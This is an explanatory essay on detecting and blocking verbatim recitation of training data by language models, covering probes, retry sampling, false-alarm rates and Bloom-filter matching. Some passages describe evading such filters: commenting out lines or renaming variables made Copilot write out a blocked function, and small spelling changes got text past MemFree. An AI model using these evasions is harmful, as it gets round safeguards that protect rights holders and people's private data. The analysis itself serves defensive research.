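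Another toy experiment supports the same conclusion. Rupa and Andy identified the three attention heads, out of 32, that contributed most to recall, and applied the penalty only to their outputs. The lowest probability of any secret fell to 0.00003, and perplexity on other text improved slightly. Applying the same penalty weight to the full hidden state left a secret probability of 0.0007 and a slightly higher perplexity. But the probe remained more accurate after the three-head version (0.894 against 0.811), so in this small model, penalizing only the three heads reduced recitation more but removed less of the signal.

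## Can a running system block recitation without many false alarms?

A running system can block most word-for-word recitation with few false alarms if it can compare its output with the training text. A system that relies on a probe alone could easily raise more false alarms than correct ones, because recitation is rare in ordinary use. A false alarm does little harm if the system just generates a second answer, but it does more if the system refuses a harmless request and leaves the user without help.

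### From a score to a decision

A detector that runs during generation repeats three steps:

1. The model produces a token, and the probe gives it a score $p_t$.
2. The system combines this with earlier scores, for example by averaging the last $w$ of them: $\bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} p_i$.
3. If the average is below a cutoff, the system passes the token to the user. Otherwise it stops, generates a replacement or shows a warning.

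A linear probe adds almost no computation. On Pythia 1B, it needs about 2,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs about a billion. A system can also score the whole response at the end, which gives it more evidence, but it must hold the text back until the model finishes. A check during prefill could run first, though it would miss recitation that starts partway through an answer.

### Discarding a response and trying again

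Patel and Wang (2024), in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, built a filter to block memorized text. They trained probes to detect when a model reproduces such text and compared them with text classifiers, which receive only the words. They report that the probes did better in a wide range of tests on unfamiliar data and needed fewer training examples and adjustable weights. The abstract gives no accuracy or false-positive rate, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

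There is good reason to expect a probe to have some advantage over a text classifier. Two models can produce the same paragraph, one from memory and the other by chance or from the prompt, and a text classifier has to give both the same score. A classifier trained on licences and speeches has also learned little that would help it recognize a memorized email. But a probe may depend on the wording more than it appears to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for other behaviours, such as flattery and deliberate underperformance, and found that removing textual evidence of the behaviour lowered their AUC by 0.08 to 0.38.

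Patel and Wang's filter uses rejection sampling. When the probe flags a response, the system throws it away and samples another. They report that this reduces memorized output.

Suppose a prompt leads to recitation with probability $q$, and the detector catches a share $r$ of recitations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other responses. The chance that an attempt passes is

$$a = q(1-r) + (1-q)(1-f)$$

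The system needs $1/a$ attempts on average, and recitations make up a share $q(1-r)/a$ of the responses that pass. With $q = 0.2$, $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, it needs 1.25 attempts, and the share of recitations falls from 20% to 1.2%. A false alarm causes one extra generation, which the user may not notice.

The method fails when the model recites every time ($q = 1$), because any response that passes is then a recitation the detector missed. If the misses were independent, at least one of five attempts would get through 23% of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because five near-identical texts would probably get similar scores. Under greedy decoding, a retry produces the same text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that a filter that rejects whole outputs may leave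 the model with nothing to output if the model is too confident in a memorized string. A practical system therefore needs a limit on retries and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

### Why false alarms outnumber detections

Let $b$ be the share of all responses that contain a recitation. The precision of the alarms is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a recitation, and the detector catches 95% of these with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 responses, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that contain a recitation and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 that don't, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 95% of recitations would raise that share to 49%.

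Published probes may not come close to those rates. A recitation detector with the rates of *CopyShield* (87% caught and 11.3% false positives) would raise 87 correct alarms and about 11,300 false ones, a precision below 1%.

### How often models recite

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured the rate in three open models, the largest with 32 billion weights. They took 10,000 samples of up to 256 tokens in each setting and searched the full training text for matches. They counted a response if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training text, excluding repeated loops.

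Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used harmless writing tasks and looked for matches in ten terabytes of web text, because the developers had not released the training data. The table applies the formula to both sets of measurements, with 95% of recitations caught:

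| Setting | Match counted | Share of responses | Precision, 1% false positives | Precision, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | | 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
| Barmina and colleagues: everyday sentences | 50 tokens | 0.4–0.9% | 28–46% | 79–90% |
| Barmina and colleagues: sentences close to the training data | 50 tokens | 1.4–2.8% | 57–73% | 93–96% |
| Barmina and colleagues: openings of training documents | 50 tokens | 9.0–13.6% | 90–94% | 99% |
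| Aerni and colleagues: writing tasks | 100 characters | about 2.5% | 71% | 96% |
| Aerni and colleagues: writing tasks | 1,000 characters | about 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

The same detector could therefore have a precision of 1% or 94%, depending on the prompts and on what counts as recitation. Most laboratory tests start from training prefixes, so a detector's precision is far higher in them than it would be on ordinary requests.

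None of these rates comes directly from a current product's traffic. Barmina and colleagues tested base models, which have no assistant training, and took their everyday sentences from a public collection rather than from users. Aerni and colleagues tested models from 2024, but they found similar amounts of overlap with the web in their writing tasks and in two collections of real conversations, which makes the tasks look fairly realistic.

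Aerni and colleagues' conversion puts 100 characters at about 25 to 33 tokens, close to the usual 32-token standard. But some of these matches aren't recitation. When they asked models for news articles about events after the models' training, the share of text that matched the web was slightly more than half the share for earlier events, counting matches of at least 50 characters. The models can't have memorized those later reports, so much of the overlap must come from common phrasing or older articles. The true rate of recitation at 100 characters is probably well below 2.5%.

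Results from code assistants are lower. GitHub (2023) reports that fewer than 1% of suggestions from its assistant Copilot match public code, and that the matches aren't spread evenly over different uses. In an earlier trial, GitHub (2021) collected 453,780 Python suggestions from employees over 396 user weeks (weeks in which one person used the tool). Plushcap's *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, a summary of that trial, puts the result at about one recitation every ten user weeks. That would be roughly 40 in total, or one in 11,000 suggestions. Training data matters as well. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mimir*, found a negligible share of memorized responses in a 1.8-billion-weight model that they trained on instructions from the start. (It has nothing to do with the MIMIR membership benchmark.)

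Barmina and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, which also helps predict how well resampling would work. Between 3.3% and 7.2% of the everyday sentences produced a long match at least once, close to the range of about 4% to 9% we would expect if every run had the same independent chance of a match. So most of these prompts rarely lead to recitation, and a second attempt would usually avoid it.

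The results were different when the prompts were openings of training documents. Between 21% and 36% of these prompts produced a long match at least once, compared with the 61% to 77% expected if matches occurred independently. The matches must have come from a minority of prompts that repeatedly led to recitation. Resampling would help much less with those prompts.

### Waiting for several flagged tokens

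False alarms add up quickly when a system can stop at any token. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean response of 500 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

An obvious remedy is to stop a response only after $m$ flagged tokens in a row. If errors are independent, the system then stops only about 0.05% of clean responses, even with $m = 2$.

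Errors probably aren't independent, though. Slonski's probe wrongly flagged whole disclaimers, so one false alarm makes another more likely on the next token. Suppose 0.1% of clean tokens still get a flag, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next token. False alarms then come in runs of ten tokens on average. The table compares the two cases. The last column assumes the probe has a 95% chance of catching each recited token, independently of the others.

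| Flagged tokens required in a row | Clean responses stopped, independent errors | Clean responses stopped, clustered errors | Average recited tokens before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 5% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 4% | 2.2 |
| 5 | almost none | 3% | 5.8 |
| 10 | almost none | 2% | 13.4 |
| 20 | almost none | 0.7% | 35.8 |

When false flags cluster, the single-token rule stops fewer clean responses, because the same number of false flags falls in fewer responses. But clustering makes waiting for a run of flags much less effective at preventing false alarms. Requiring ten flags in a row would still stop 2% of clean responses. Requiring 20 would take 36 recited tokens on average, which is longer than the entire 32-token suffix in most experiments.

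Requiring an unbroken run is also needlessly strict, since one missed token resets the count. The probe in this example flags all of the first ten recited tokens only 60% of the time, but it flags at least seven of them 99.9% of the time. A rule of seven flags in the last ten tokens would catch recitation much sooner. This rule would still raise false alarms on a disclaimer that the probe flags from beginning to end. To prevent those, the developer has to improve the probe, for example by adding disclaimers to its non-memorized training examples.

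A short buffer can hide the detection delay from the user. If the system always holds back the latest 20 tokens, and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the text appears 0.4 seconds late and then continues at its normal speed. Without a buffer, the user sees whatever the model wrote before the system stopped it. A leak of thirteen tokens matters little if the text is a novel, but it can reveal a whole phone number.

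### Checking the output against the training text

A developer who has the training text can look for matches directly. Ippolito and colleagues propose MemFree decoding, which checks each proposed token before the model outputs it. If the token and the nine before it match a stored 10-token sequence, the system sets the token's probability to zero and chooses another.

Storing the list in full would take too much space, so the system uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For every stored sequence, a few hash functions (fixed formulas that turn text into numbers) pick positions in the row, and the system sets those bits to 1. To check a new sequence, it looks up the bits at that sequence's positions. If any of them is 0, the sequence isn't in the list, so the filter never misses a stored sequence. If all are 1, the sequence is probably in the list, but other sequences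 may have set the same bits, which occasionally causes a false alarm.

For $N$ sequences and a false-positive rate of $f$, the filter needs

$$m = \frac{-N\ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. That is 9.6 bits per sequence for a rate of 1% and 14.4 bits for 0.1%. Ten times fewer false alarms of this kind cost only 50% more memory, whereas raising a probe's cutoff to avoid false alarms makes it miss more recitations. A false alarm in MemFree also changes just one token, and Ippolito and colleagues found no effect on the model's performance in other tasks.

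Their filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile took up just 1.6 gigabytes because it stored only sequences that occur at least ten times. It would therefore let through rare personal information. Storing every 10-token sequence would take 40.5 gigabytes, which is still manageable for a large service.

The more serious weakness is that MemFree lets close variants through. Ippolito and colleagues tested it on 50-token continuations from GPT-Neo models with 125 million to six billion weights. It made the output less similar to the original, especially for text with many copies. But the output often passed the filter with a few tokens changed, such as "&" for "and", a spelling mistake or different spacing, and a reader would still recognise the passage.

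Users can also get around a filter that blocks only exact matches. Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, which stopped it from completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when Ippolito and colleagues put a comment sign in front of each line, or gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the function out. They also counted continuations that were nearly the same as the original (a score above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared runs of words). With no filter in place, these were up to twice as common as exact copies.

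A probe might catch some of these variants because it doesn't need an exact match, although Slonski's probe did poorly on a speech rewritten with synonyms. A useful experiment would run a probe on the variants that pass MemFree and count how many it flags at a false-positive rate low enough for real use.

### The corpus or the model's internals

An index requires the training text or a good substitute, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model usually has no access to the training text. Barmina and colleagues needed 52 terabytes and 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours for a searchable index of OLMo 3's training data. Unlike a Bloom filter, their index can retrieve the documents that contain a match.

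A probe needs the model's hidden states. Anyone who runs an open model can read them, even if its training data is secret, but a customer who only receives text from a commercial service cannot. The probe's developer still needs some passages that the model is known to recite.

A company with both a probe and a search index could run the probe first and search the index only when the probe raises an alarm. In the example with 100,000 responses, this would mean 1,094 searches, which would clear nearly all of the 999 false alarms. The search would also wrongly clear any close variant that the probe had correctly flagged. Searching may be fast enough to make the probe unnecessary for exact matches. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds per suggestion for its search of billions of files. A probe is more likely to be useful for catching text that an exact search misses.

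### Quotations and wanted copies

A correct alarm isn't always a good reason to block. If a user asks for the MIT licence, the model should recite it word for word. Much of the recitation in ordinary use is similarly harmless. The long matches Barmina and colleagues found after everyday sentences included Bible passages and reading-comprehension texts, and academic sentences often led to open-access licence notices. Alarms on all of these count as successes in the precision figures above.

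Quotations are harder to judge. Aerni and colleagues found that models reproduced interview statements and famous film lines, sometimes with the right source and sometimes with a wrong one or none. A probe can't tell these cases apart, because the model is reciting from memory in all of them. A system would have to look for quotation marks and a source in the output, then check that the source is correct.

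An index can identify the original, which makes some of these decisions easier. Copilot can notify the user instead of blocking a match. GitHub says the notice lists the repositories containing the code and any licences it detects, so the programmer can decide whether to keep the suggestion. According to GitHub's *Code referencing*, the search covers only public repositories and doesn't check suggestions that the user has altered. A match on commonly used code doesn't show that anybody's work needs protection. GitHub's *Find matching code* suggests prompting Copilot for such code to test the feature, and its example is a file called fizz-buzz, a standard beginner's exercise.

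Text the user supplied should also be exempt. When Aerni and colleagues measured a match, they subtracted the longest stretch it shared with the prompt. A deployed filter could do the same, so a request to correct a pasted article wouldn't trigger it.

### What the user gets after a stop

Some commercial systems already halt during generation. Google Cloud lists "RECITATION" among the reasons a model may stop, and defines it as output that potentially contains copyright violations. Google gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't explain how the check works, so this filter isn't evidence for or against probes. Aerni and colleagues saw the same error from Gemini 1.5, and also saw OpenAI models occasionally stop mid-sentence.

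An abrupt stop is the worst response to a false alarm, because the user gets only part of an answer. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a thread on a Google forum, a developer complained that the check had stopped output based on the developer's own content. Someone replied that the check can't be bypassed and suggested retrying or raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. Raising the temperature may not help much, since Aerni and colleagues found almost no difference in reproduction between temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

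Changing the instructions seems more promising. When Aerni and colleagues told Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text, the share of output that overlapped with the web fell from about 16% to 6%. Models given this instruction still sometimes copied passages of 600 to 700 characters. A system could add the instruction only after an alarm, then generate a new answer and check that too, which would leave other users' answers unchanged. After an alarm, it could also try steering the hidden states, though this could make the text worse.

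### Moving to a new model

An index still works after the developer replaces the model if the index covers the new training data. A new model needs a new probe, and even further training of the same model could shift the old probe's scores enough to make its cutoff wrong. Patel and Wang's results on unfamiliar data are encouraging for new kinds of text, but a probe must still be recalibrated for a new model.

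Calibration takes more data than most probe studies have used. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 clean responses without a single false alarm. With the 400 neutral inputs in *CopyShield*, zero false alarms would only show that the rate was below about 0.75%. The responses should come from the model's real traffic, including disclaimers, lists and code, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. Somebody also has to search the training text for the responses to confirm that they are clean, so even a system that runs on a probe alone needs access to the corpus, or a close substitute, during testing.
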